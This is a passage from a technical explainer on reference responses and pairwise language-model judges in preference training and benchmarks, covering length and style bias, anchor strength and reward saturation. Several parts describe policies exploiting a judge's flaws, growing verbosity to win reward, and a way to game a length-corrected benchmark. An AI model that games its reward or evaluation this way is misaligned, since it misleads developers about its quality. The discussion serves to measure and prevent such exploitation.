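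The Nash solution also changes gradually when opinion shifts. Suppose Reader 1's type makes up 30 per cent of the population and the other two types 35 per cent each. B then has a slightly higher Borda score than A or C, so ordinary reward training without a KL penalty would put all the probability on B. The Nash solution gives A a probability of 0.4, and B and C 0.3 each.

Munos and colleagues use an algorithm called Nash-MD to find the solution without circling. It trains the policy against a blend of the current policy and the model that training started from. The reward is the policy's probability of beating that blend, minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that this process converges to the solution of the game with the penalty included, for an idealised policy that has a separate probability for each response.

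"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested several blends of the starting model and the current policy as the training opponent on a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the final judge. A policy trained only against the starting model beat it 94 per cent of the time. A Nash-MD policy, whose opponent was mostly the current policy, beat the starting model 98 per cent of the time and the first policy 84 per cent of the time.

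This supports changing the opponent during training, but it isn't evidence of a cycle, because the first policy was worse even at beating the opponent it had trained against. A more likely explanation is that that policy soon won almost every comparison, which left little difference in reward to learn from. Munos and colleagues also used the same training settings for all the blends, so better tuning might change the gap.

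Nash learning has drawbacks too. An opponent has to write a new response at each step and, as with BRPO, the win probability doesn't track progress. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) also object that preparing for the worst opponent is pessimistic, and that it isn't clear why a language model should be trained that way. In the three-way cycle, for any response a user receives, there is another that two-thirds of readers would prefer.

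Halpern and colleagues describe a theoretical result in favour of the Nash solution, about how much average satisfaction a method can lose by using only pairwise choices. When people's choices closely follow their preferences, the Nash solution's worst possible loss is at most about half that of the Borda winner, and no method using the same data can guarantee a smaller loss.

The practical benefit depends on how large the cycles are. Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences are nearly additive, the Nash solution is close to the result of ordinary reward training in which each response's reward is its average advantage over responses from the reference policy. Their analysis suggests that two rounds of training remove most of the remaining difference.

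### When one reference is enough

If we want to know whether a new model beats an old one, we can use the old model's responses as the only references. The win rate then measures this directly, so we don't need to assume transitivity.

It can also give a good rough ranking of models that differ clearly in quality. Brocai and Becker argue that contradictions are mostly harmless because they occur on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong verdict has little effect on the ranking. One of their judges, Gemma-3-4B, picked the same school text in both orders for only 22 per cent of pairs. Yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the human one, almost the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78 per cent of pairs.

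That argument is weaker for training rewards. Brocai and Becker combined many comparisons to rank each text, so errors on close pairs could average out. In training, a response is usually compared with only one reference, perhaps in both orders, and its reward depends on that result alone. The policy's responses also tend to become more alike as training continues, which makes it harder to tell them apart by comparing each one with a reference.

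A developer can check this before training by sampling a few hundred pairs of responses to the same prompts and having the judge compare each pair directly, in both orders. If the direct winner is nearly always the response with the higher win probability against the reference, a tournament would use more compute for little benefit. If the two often disagree on pairs where the direct preference is strong, the choice of reference determines which responses the policy learns to write.

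## How do the length and style of the reference change the score?

Any difference between two responses, including length and formatting, can affect a pairwise judge's verdict. Response A on the bread question has 18 words. It looks thorough next to response B, which has nine, but thin next to a 300-word reference about starch chemistry and reviving stale loaves. A long answer may therefore gain much more from its length against a short reference than against a long one.

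In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the 805 prompts within five length ranges. The same model then compared each answer with AlpacaEval's standard reference, which it had also written. These references average 364 words.

| Average length of new responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
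| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

One model wrote all these answers, but its win rate varied by 50 percentage points. The win rate rose above 50 per cent at about the length where the new answers became longer than the references, then fell when the answers became very long.

### Matching the reference's length to the response

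Hu and colleagues also kept the new responses the same and changed the references. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five references for each prompt, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, and compares each response with the reference in the same range. Twenty-five people who work with language models also judged the responses against both kinds of reference.

| What GPT-4 Turbo was asked for | Standard reference, people | Standard reference, judge | Matched reference, people | Matched reference, judge |
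|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief answer | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| A detailed answer | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| A detailed, relevant and logical answer | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Changing the references raised the brief answers' win rate by 19 points when people judged them, although the answers stayed the same. People therefore respond to the contrast in length too. The judge gave win rates 3 to 5 points higher than people did with the standard references, but within about 1 point of theirs with matched references.

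The brief answers still lost most of the matched comparisons, possibly because the length ranges are wide. The shortest range covers 0 to 200 words and its references average 146, so a 40-word answer can be compared with a reference several times its length.

Using references about as long as the responses also reduced the apparent benefit of training, but most of it remained. Hu and colleagues tested the TÜLU 2 models before and after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate scorer. DPO made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses 45 per cent longer. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the standard references and 7.0 points against the length-matched ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points.

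### Useful content or just more words?

A longer answer can win because it contains more of what the reader needs, which is not a bias. Hu and colleagues try to separate this from length bias by splitting quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the response. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much information the response adds beyond what the prompt determines.

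Answers copied three times, which made them longer without adding information, won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, so length alone evidently did not determine the judge's choices.

Entropy doesn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant information. A history of the refrigerator would add information to an answer about stale bread without making it more useful. Hu and colleagues count such padding as a loss of desirability. They can attribute to desirability any loss that information mass doesn't explain, so the split between the two describes the results better than it predicts them.

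*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) provides other evidence that judges reward more than length. Nine language models and trained human annotators rated the same 5,364 responses, with the models rating them one at a time. The models gave longer responses higher ratings, but this association almost disappeared after controlling for the human ratings. Either the longer responses were better, or both people and models favor longer responses.

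Pointwise scorers can also favour length. Hu and colleagues tested ten, and all gave detailed answers the highest scores and brief answers the lowest. But because these scorers rate each response separately, a longer reference can't change which new response does best, as it can with a pairwise judge.

### Correcting the win rate for length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval keeps the standard references and estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's probabilities. For a model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, the predicted log-odds that the new response wins are

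(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

The first term is the general gap between the models. In the second, Δ is the new response's length minus the reference's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the regression's weight on length. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so extra words have less effect as the length difference grows. The third term lets the gap between the models vary with γ_x, the prompt's difficulty for the baseline.

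Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose φ is 1, the other terms add up to 0, and a response is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives a win probability of 0.68. Setting the length term to zero lowers that probability to 0.5.

Correcting for length makes the benchmark harder to manipulate. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose made its raw win rate range from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. Across 38 models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value was 0.07, so this improvement could be due to chance.

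The method assumes that we want to compare responses at equal length. If the extra words contain an explanation that the user needed, the correction removes credit for it. The method also uses one value of φ for each model, which assumes that extra length helps equally whether the user asks for a poem or the date of an event.

A developer can exploit the length correction by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters, because the regression then attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent and the corrected rate was 25.9 per cent. Penalising large values of the length coefficient φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent.

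The regression is also unreliable when nearly all of a model's responses are much longer than the references. In Hu and colleagues' test, the corrected win rate fell from 54.3 to 36.2 per cent as the average length rose from 708 to 913 words, while the raw rate fell by only 4 points. At these lengths, tanh is probably close to 1 on most prompts, so the regression has little variation to use in separating the effect of length from other effects.

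Hu and colleagues criticise the correction because it gave GPT-4 Turbo's brief answers a rate of 35.2 per cent, while people gave them 10.8. But people compared those answers with longer references, and the correction estimates the rate at equal length. The human rate with references of matched length, 29.6 per cent, is a fairer test. The corrected rates for the three kinds of answer are off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points when compared with human rates for matched references, instead of 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3. Matched references still did better than the correction, but they require a reference in every length range.

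### Controlling for formatting as well

Chatbot Arena later adopted a similar correction for its human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists as features in the site's Bradley–Terry model. Length had by far the largest effect.

LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, reported that the correction moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a tie for first place on hard prompts. However, the data come from ordinary votes rather than an experiment, so the regression can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

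Statistical style control is still in use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which ranks models by human votes as of September 2025, controls for length, formatting and loading time. Arena-Hard's designers offer Chatbot Arena's style control for their model judge's verdicts.

Chatbot Arena measures the difference in length as (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the two lengths. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The site has no fixed reference, but applying the formula to one shows how the reference's length could change what a policy learns:

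| New response | 50-word reference | 300-word reference | 900-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.33 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 300 words | 0.71 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 600 words | 0.85 | 0.33 | −0.20 |

If a judge's log-odds followed this formula, a short reference would favour all three responses. But lengthening a response from 300 to 600 words would add only 0.13 against the 50-word reference, compared with 0.33 against the 300-word one. The incentive to write more is strongest when the reference is about as long as the response. A real judge may follow a different curve, so a developer would have to measure it.

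### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a change of style can make a losing response win. Four open-weight Llama and Qwen models judged pairs of responses from MT-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or errors, and the judges evaluated the pair again.

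When the judges compared the responses directly, the rewritten losing response won about 35 per cent of the time. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, it scored higher than the winning response about 9 per cent of the time. The rates were nearly the same for all three styles.

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that judges are harder to distract when they score each response separately. But the scores may instead be too coarse to register small changes. The researchers also tested pairs of responses that followed the same formatting rules equally well but differed in style. Separate scores tied on 85 to 93 per cent of these pairs, and direct comparisons on only 2 to 7 per cent. A tie was the right answer, because the judges were told to assess only the formatting rules. But a judge that can't distinguish the responses would also produce ties, as GPT-5 often did when it scored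 responses separately in Landesberg's tests.

In a further experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took responses that broke one, two or three formatting rules and made them more assertive. Scoring each response separately remained about as accurate at identifying the response that followed the rules. Direct comparison became much less accurate, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two rules. Coarse scoring therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the separate scores reflected the broken rules and barely changed with the tone.

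But formatting rules are unusually easy to score, because a judge can count how many a response follows. Answers to MT-Bench's open-ended questions can't be scored by counting, so coarse scores may still explain part of the gap between 35 and 9 per cent. o3-mini may also have made some responses clearer when it rewrote them, since it is a stronger writer than several of the models that wrote the originals. Rewriting the responses in a neutral style would have tested this.

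The study changed the style of only one of the two responses being compared, and neither was a fixed reference. If judges respond to contrast, an assertive reference should cancel much of an assertive response's advantage and put plain responses at a disadvantage, but the study didn't test the effect of changing a reference's style.

### When responses grow during training

In training, the policy can learn any style that the judge rewards. MiniMax found that its judge for M1 favoured long responses over concise ones that might have been better. It diversified the judge's training data, added examples designed to expose the judge's weaknesses and refined its architecture, but the bias often still affected reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that a policy in training can write responses unlike any in the judge's training or test data.

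MiniMax monitored response length throughout training. If the policy was gaining reward by writing longer responses without completing more tasks or reasoning more deeply, the developers immediately recalibrated the judge. They also limited the influence of extreme rewards. They give no figures for how much each measure helped.

The effect of length could also depend on where the reference comes from. A stored reference stays the same length while the policy's responses grow, so any advantage from being longer should eventually level off. If the reference comes from the policy's current group of responses, it grows with them, so being longer than the reference can keep raising the score however long the responses become.

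Length-matched references would let the policy influence which reference it is compared with by changing the length of its response. In AdapAlpaca, the references of up to 200 words won only 20.7 per cent of their comparisons with the standard ones, so a policy might gain reward by writing short answers that are compared with weaker references. Responses in the same GRPO group could also be compared with different references, and their rewards would no longer be directly comparable.

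### Reasoning that the judge never reads

NVIDIA had a different problem with its Nemotron 3 Nano model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. Responses grew rapidly during training, but most of the growth was in the reasoning. The judge was given only the answers, so a bias towards long texts can't directly explain that growth. The extra reasoning may have improved the answers, but NVIDIA considered much of it unnecessary for ordinary chat prompts.

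Recalibrating the judge would not address the cost of that reasoning, so NVIDIA changed the reward instead. For each response in a group of 16, it calculates

w = 1 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length),

subtracts the group's average w, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the judge's score. It does this separately for the reasoning and the answer. In a group of four with reasoning of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the adjustments would be about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28.

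The length adjustment always gives the shortest reasoning half a point more than the longest, on a judge's scale of 1 to 5. It does so even when the lengths range only from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, so it can reward trivial differences.

NVIDIA also gives an extra 0.5 points to the response with the shortest reasoning, and another 0.5 to the one with the shortest answer, but only if the judge's score for that response is in roughly the top fifth of the group. This prevents a short, bad response from getting the bonus. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30 per cent during training without a loss of accuracy.

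*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lowers the reward for longer responses only among winners. It pairs the responses in a group at random and judges each pair in both orders. A response that loses in both orders gets a fixed negative reward. A response that wins in both gets a positive reward of the same size, multiplied by the length of the group's shortest winner divided by its own length. If the winners have 100 and 200 tokens, the longer one gets half the reward of the shorter one.

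Under Cao and colleagues' rule, a long winner still gets a positive reward, so the rule alone can't make winning worse than losing. NVIDIA's adjustment can, if the judge's scores are close and the lengths are far apart. But Cao and colleagues' rule favours a short response that beat a weak opponent over a long one that beat a strong opponent. They did not test training without the rule, so its effect is unknown.

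### Does a judge favour references from its own family?

A judge may also give higher scores to responses in the style of its own model family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this by comparing each judge's ratings with human ratings of the same responses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own responses higher than the human ratings would predict. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but about as large as the gap between some of the best models.

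These judges rated one response at a time, so the results don't directly show how they would treat a reference. Dubois and colleagues come closer. They had three models judge responses against the same GPT-4 Turbo references:

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4-0613 | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
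| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both preferred GPT-4 Turbo's references to their own responses. Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, but it also scored GPT-3.5 Turbo 9.6 points higher, so much of the difference may be because Mistral Large is a more lenient judge. The clearest hint that judges favor their own model family is the gap between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-0613, which was 22.8 points when Claude 3 Opus was the judge and 10.2 when GPT-4 Turbo was.

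A direct test would use equally good references, as rated by people, from two model families and check whether each judge gives new responses lower scores when the reference comes from its own family. If a judge's preference for its own family lowers every new response's log-odds by the same amount, it has the same effect as a stronger reference. But if the judge is responding to a recognisable style, the policy could raise its reward by imitating that style without improving its answers.

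## How strong should the reference be?

An improvement raises the score only if it changes the judge's verdict. Suppose a policy learns to add a useful tip about reviving stale loaves to its answer on the bread question. The answer would have beaten a barely readable reference anyway, and it may lose to a food scientist's full explanation with or without the tip. The tip is most likely to change the verdict when the answer and the reference are about equally good.

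### Where the win probability is most sensitive

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win probability is p = σ(d), where d is the new response's score minus the reference's. The slope of this curve is

σ′(d) = e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d))² = p(1 − p),

because p is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) and 1 − p is e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)). A small gain g in the response's score therefore raises the win probability by about p(1 − p) × g. With a gain of 0.1, p rises by 0.025 if the responses are tied, but by less than 0.002 if the new response already wins 98 per cent of the time.

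p(1 − p) also matters when the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, because it is the variance of that reward. The last column below gives the chance that eight responses, each with the same win probability, all get the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal.

| Score difference d | Win probability p | p(1 − p) | All eight verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1% |
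| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 86% |

The figures are the same for a reference that is too strong, with p and 1 − p exchanged.

Work on maths training reached the same formula, where p is the share of attempts that pass a checker. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the learning signal that is proportional to p(1 − p), and keeps only prompts of intermediate difficulty. *DARE* (2026) samples such prompts more often but keeps some easy and hard ones, partly so that the policy doesn't forget easy skills. A developer who can't change the references could use either method to choose prompts that the policy wins about half the time.

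When the rewards are probabilities, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges both these small differences and the judge's random errors. If the true differences between eight responses have shrunk to 0.002 and the judge's errors are around 0.01, the advantages will mostly reflect the errors.

### Twenty-two anchors on one benchmark

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the anchor's strength affects rankings. They used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five judges compared every pair of models, making 866,250 comparisons in total. For each judge, the researchers used the Kendall correlation to measure how well the ranking from each anchor matched the ranking from all pairs.

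With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a correlation of 0.957. The worst was o3, the top-ranked model, with 0.818. The 22 models form 231 pairs, and using Gemma as the anchor put 5 of them in the wrong order, while using o3 put 21 in the wrong order. Correlations were low for the strongest and weakest anchors and higher for those in between.

The full results are less tidy:

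| Anchor | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.835 |
| o1 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.948 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 0.922 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.766 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.873 |

o3 was the worst anchor with all five judges. The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model, was a poor anchor with three judges but better than average with the two GPT-OSS judges. Gemma was below average with GPT-OSS 20B. The judges rank the models differently, so a model that one judge ranks in the middle may not be in the middle for another.

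A smaller test on AlpacaEval, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, gives clearer evidence against very weak anchors. Using Falcon 40B, an old model far behind the others, as the anchor gave a correlation of only 0.600, compared with 0.964 for Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B. *Language Model Council* (2024) had reported the same problem when ranking models on subjective tasks. In a trial run, its reference model, GPT-4-0613, was too weak, which inflated the other models' scores and made the best ones hard to tell apart.

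### How many prompts tell two models apart?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain the inverted U by counting informative prompts. A prompt is informative about two models if they get different verdicts against the anchor. For example, if o3 is the anchor and both models lose to it by the same margin, the prompt gives no evidence about which model is better.

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45 per cent of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, 51 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick and 61 per cent with o3 Mini, the highest share. The figure for o3 is as high as 45 per cent because the judge's verdicts have five levels, so a slight loss and a clear loss count as different. The rankings used only wins, ties and losses, so they were based on less information than these percentages suggest.

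If a consistent judge records only wins and losses, even an ideal anchor would fail to separate about half the pairs of models. An anchor in the middle of 21 other models has 10 on one side and 11 on the other. It separates the 110 pairs with one model on each side, but not the 100 pairs with both models on the same side.

The researchers then calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose model A gets the better verdict on 55 per cent of the prompts that separate it from model B. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, a simple count of wins needs 617 informative prompts. The total depends on the anchor:

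| Share of informative prompts won by A | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 is therefore too small to separate closely matched models reliably with either anchor. With an average anchor, detecting a 55 per cent edge takes 1,143 prompts, or 930 if the test also uses the size of each win, and the benchmark has only 750. Comparing A and B directly would take only 617 prompts if the judge never declared a tie.

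Wasted prompts don't fully explain why o3 is such a poor anchor. If they did, its ranking should catch up as the benchmark grows. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average anchor agreed with human rankings about as well as the all-pairs method did once there were around 600 prompts, but o3 remained far behind even at 750. One possible reason is that a model can do well against a very strong anchor by occasionally giving excellent responses, but needs consistently decent ones to do well against a middling anchor.

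### Does the anchor matter as much as the judge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with human votes on Chatbot Arena. When the judges compared all pairs, the correlation was 0.514 for the best judge and 0.333 for the worst, a difference of 0.18. Using the best anchor instead of the worst raised the correlation by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. They conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge.

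The comparison somewhat overstates the anchor's importance. The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options, and there were 22 anchors but only five judges. Much of the gap between anchors also comes from o3, and without it the differences shrink to between 0.13 and 0.20. That is still similar to the difference between judges, and o3 is a relevant case because benchmark designers often choose a top model as the anchor.

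Avoiding a bad anchor takes little testing. The researchers estimated each anchor's share of informative prompts from only 10 prompts and a few models, and the estimates correlated at 0.86 or higher with the full-benchmark values. Using several anchors also helps, but less than avoiding the strongest model. A single random anchor had an average correlation of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.82 for o3.

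A good anchor becomes too weak as the models on the leaderboard improve. Arena-Hard v2.0's baseline for hard prompts, o3 Mini, suited these 22 models well. Today's best models would probably beat it on most prompts, so a leaderboard of those models would need a stronger anchor.

### Reference strength in training

The same thing happens when a policy improves past its reference during training. If the two start with equal scores and the policy's score rises by 3, its win probability reaches 0.95. A further small improvement then raises the reward by less than a fifth as much as it would have at the start.

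A stronger reference would seem to be the answer. Xu and colleagues favour good references because they give the policy room to go from losing to winning. But a policy that almost never wins has little to learn from. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, tested both extremes by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write long texts with PPO. The reward was 1 for beating a stored reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They repeated the training with references from different sources:

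| Source of the references | Score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The model itself | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available response to each prompt | 82.51 |

Training with the strongest references left the model worse than before. Lei and colleagues attribute this to rewards that were too rare early on, which made learning unstable. They also say that the model's own responses were too easy to beat when used as references, so progress stopped once the model won most comparisons. Yet the model trained with its own responses as references scored only 0.18 points below the best result, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations of similar models.

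The formula p(1 − p) is symmetric around p = 0.5, so the signal is as weak when the reference is much too weak as when it is much too strong. The two cases differ in training because p rises as the policy improves. If the references are the policy's own responses, p starts near 0.5, where the signal is strongest, and the signal fades only after the policy has improved. With much stronger references, p starts near 0 and may stay there because the policy has so little signal to learn from.

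Lei and colleagues may also have made every reference harder to beat. They assumed that judges favour the response shown first, so they always put the policy's response second to push the policy to write better. If the judge did have that bias, this had the same effect as raising the reference's score, which would have hurt most where the policy already rarely won.

Their own method starts each prompt with a weak reference and replaces it with the next stronger one when the policy's response beats it. The average score on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.17 before reinforcement learning to 83.41 without a schedule and 84.49 with this one. On WritingBench alone, training with the schedule gave a score of 87.23, only slightly above the 86.98 from fixed Qwen-Plus references, even though the run with the schedule used more prompts.

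One weakness of the schedule is that it replaces a reference after a single win and never returns to the easier one. A policy that wins only one comparison in five will move to a harder reference after five attempts on average. Requiring several wins would prevent this but take more comparisons.

### Should the reference move with the policy?

Jia and colleagues go further and draw each reference from the policy's current responses, so that it can't become outdated. But a random draw can give a poorly matched reference. If a consistent judge compares a group of 16 responses with one random member, that reference separates on average only a third of the pairs among the other 15, while one from the middle would separate just over half. BRPO's filter for lopsided groups raises the average to 47 per cent.

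Matching the reference's strength to the policy isn't enough either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a travel-planning agent using a response from the current policy as the anchor. The agent beat the benchmark's baseline answers 27.8 per cent of the time, up from 16.4 per cent before reinforcement learning. When they added a knockout tournament after the anchor comparisons, the win rate rose to 32.5 per cent, close to the 32.9 per cent they got from comparing every pair.

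The main drawback of a moving reference is that the reward no longer measures progress, which is why Jia and colleagues needed a separate scorer. A policy that is getting worse by exploiting the judge's flaws still wins about half its comparisons, because its references exploit them too. With fixed references, a win rate that climbs towards 100 per cent while people see no improvement is a clear warning.

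*RRC* (2026) argues for fixed references because their quality doesn't depend on the changing policy, which makes the comparison more stable. Its method samples a few responses from the reference policy and rewards each new response for how many of them it beats. An improving policy will eventually beat them all, so the reward still saturates, but references of different strengths can delay this. Suppose three references have scores of −2, 0 and 2. When the policy's score reaches 3, its average win probability is nearly twice as sensitive to further gains as it would be with the middle reference alone, but at a score of 0 it is about 40 per cent less sensitive.

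*OneReward* (2025), which trains an image generator, uses a running average of the policy's recent parameters as its reference. The reference therefore improves along with the policy but lags behind it. According to the paper, weak references make comparisons too easy and may lead to reward hacking.

### A reference as a target

Saturation can also be useful. Someone ranking many models wants to tell even the best ones apart, but someone training a single model may only want its answers to reach a certain standard, and may prefer the reward to level off beyond it. A policy that keeps gaining reward past that standard may be exploiting the judge's errors.

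*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the logistic function for this reason. The reward rises fastest when the policy is as good as the reference, and it can never exceed 1. This limit no longer holds if the reference is continually updated to the policy's latest responses, because the policy can always earn more by beating them.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of the win probability instead. The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − p, so the reward flattens only above the reference:

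| Win probability | Slope of the win probability | Slope of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With this reward, a reference that is too strong no longer removes the training signal. When a response scores far below the reference, the logarithm rises almost as fast as the raw score, so training against an unreachable reference amounts to ordinary reward training. If the reference is too weak, the reward still saturates early.

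Wang, Nagpal and colleagues recommend a good reference that the model can achieve. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and set the target at the 85th percentile of their scores, well above the middle, where a leaderboard's anchor should be. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the target. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score for the same drift from the starting model.

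They used a pointwise scorer, and the logarithm may work less well with a pairwise judge. Raising the win probability from 0.001 to 0.01 would earn almost four times as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, and few judges can measure such small probabilities reliably.

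## Does the same win probability mean the same thing on different prompts?

If the responses to two prompts both have a win probability of 0.95, this means only that each is equally likely, by the judge's estimate, to beat its reference. The two responses may still differ greatly in quality, because their references differ in quality. The same difference in score may also reflect a larger improvement on one prompt than on the other.

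This question matters whenever someone combines results from many prompts. A benchmark averages win probabilities over hundreds of prompts, and a training run divides a limited amount of policy change among thousands.

### The reference's quality replaces the offset

Suppose a pointwise scorer's output is r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x), where q is quality on a scale shared by all prompts and c is the per-prompt offset. Subtracting the score of the reference response y\* gives

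r(x, y) − r(x, y\*) = q(x, y) − q(x, y\*).

The offset cancels, but the win probability now depends on the reference's quality. An answer of quality 1 to the bread question has a win probability of 0.95 if the reference's quality is −2. A cover letter of quality 4 has the same win probability against a reference of quality 1, although the letter is a much better response.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this harms selection when a developer picks the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. They scored the responses with six reward models and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, from each response's score, the average score of twelve reference responses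 to the same prompt.

The subtraction doesn't change the order of the responses to any one prompt, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. That is a substantial loss, since selecting by raw scores gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection.

Raw scores were informative for comparing prompts in this test, even though preference training leaves the offset undetermined. A prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. On a prompt that is easy for language models, the references are good too, so subtracting their average score removes the credit for a good response.

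Raw scores still vary too much between prompts. In the 18 models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined, differences between prompts made up 45 to 65 per cent of the variation in scores, but only 26 per cent of the variation in human ratings.

### The scale can vary too

The same difference in quality may also produce different score differences on different prompts. Under Bradley–Terry, a score difference measures how consistently people prefer one response. Nearly everyone may prefer an answer about bread that gives the right cause, while an equally large improvement to a poem may divide readers. If one unit of quality adds 2 to the log-odds on the bread question and 0.5 on the poem, a response one unit better than the reference has a win probability of 0.88 on the bread question and 0.62 on the poem.

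*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that a reward model's scores had different scales across 512 very similar prompts. Each prompt asks for a polite but firm ending to a sentence that begins "Thank you for your", and only the next word or phrase varies. The researchers therefore standardised each prompt's scores using that prompt's mean and standard deviation.

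*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that calibration makes rewards comparable across prompts. About 80 per cent of the responses that receive a calibrated reward of 0.8 should be correct. This works well when "correct" has the same meaning on every prompt, as in maths. A calibrated win probability of 0.8 is also reliable, but it is the probability of beating a different reference on each prompt.

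### The same improvement on two prompts

Suppose the scale is the same on two prompts, and the policy's score rises by one unit on each. The policy started level with the reference on one prompt and three units ahead on the other.

| | Policy level with the reference | Policy three units ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability before | 0.50 | 0.95 |
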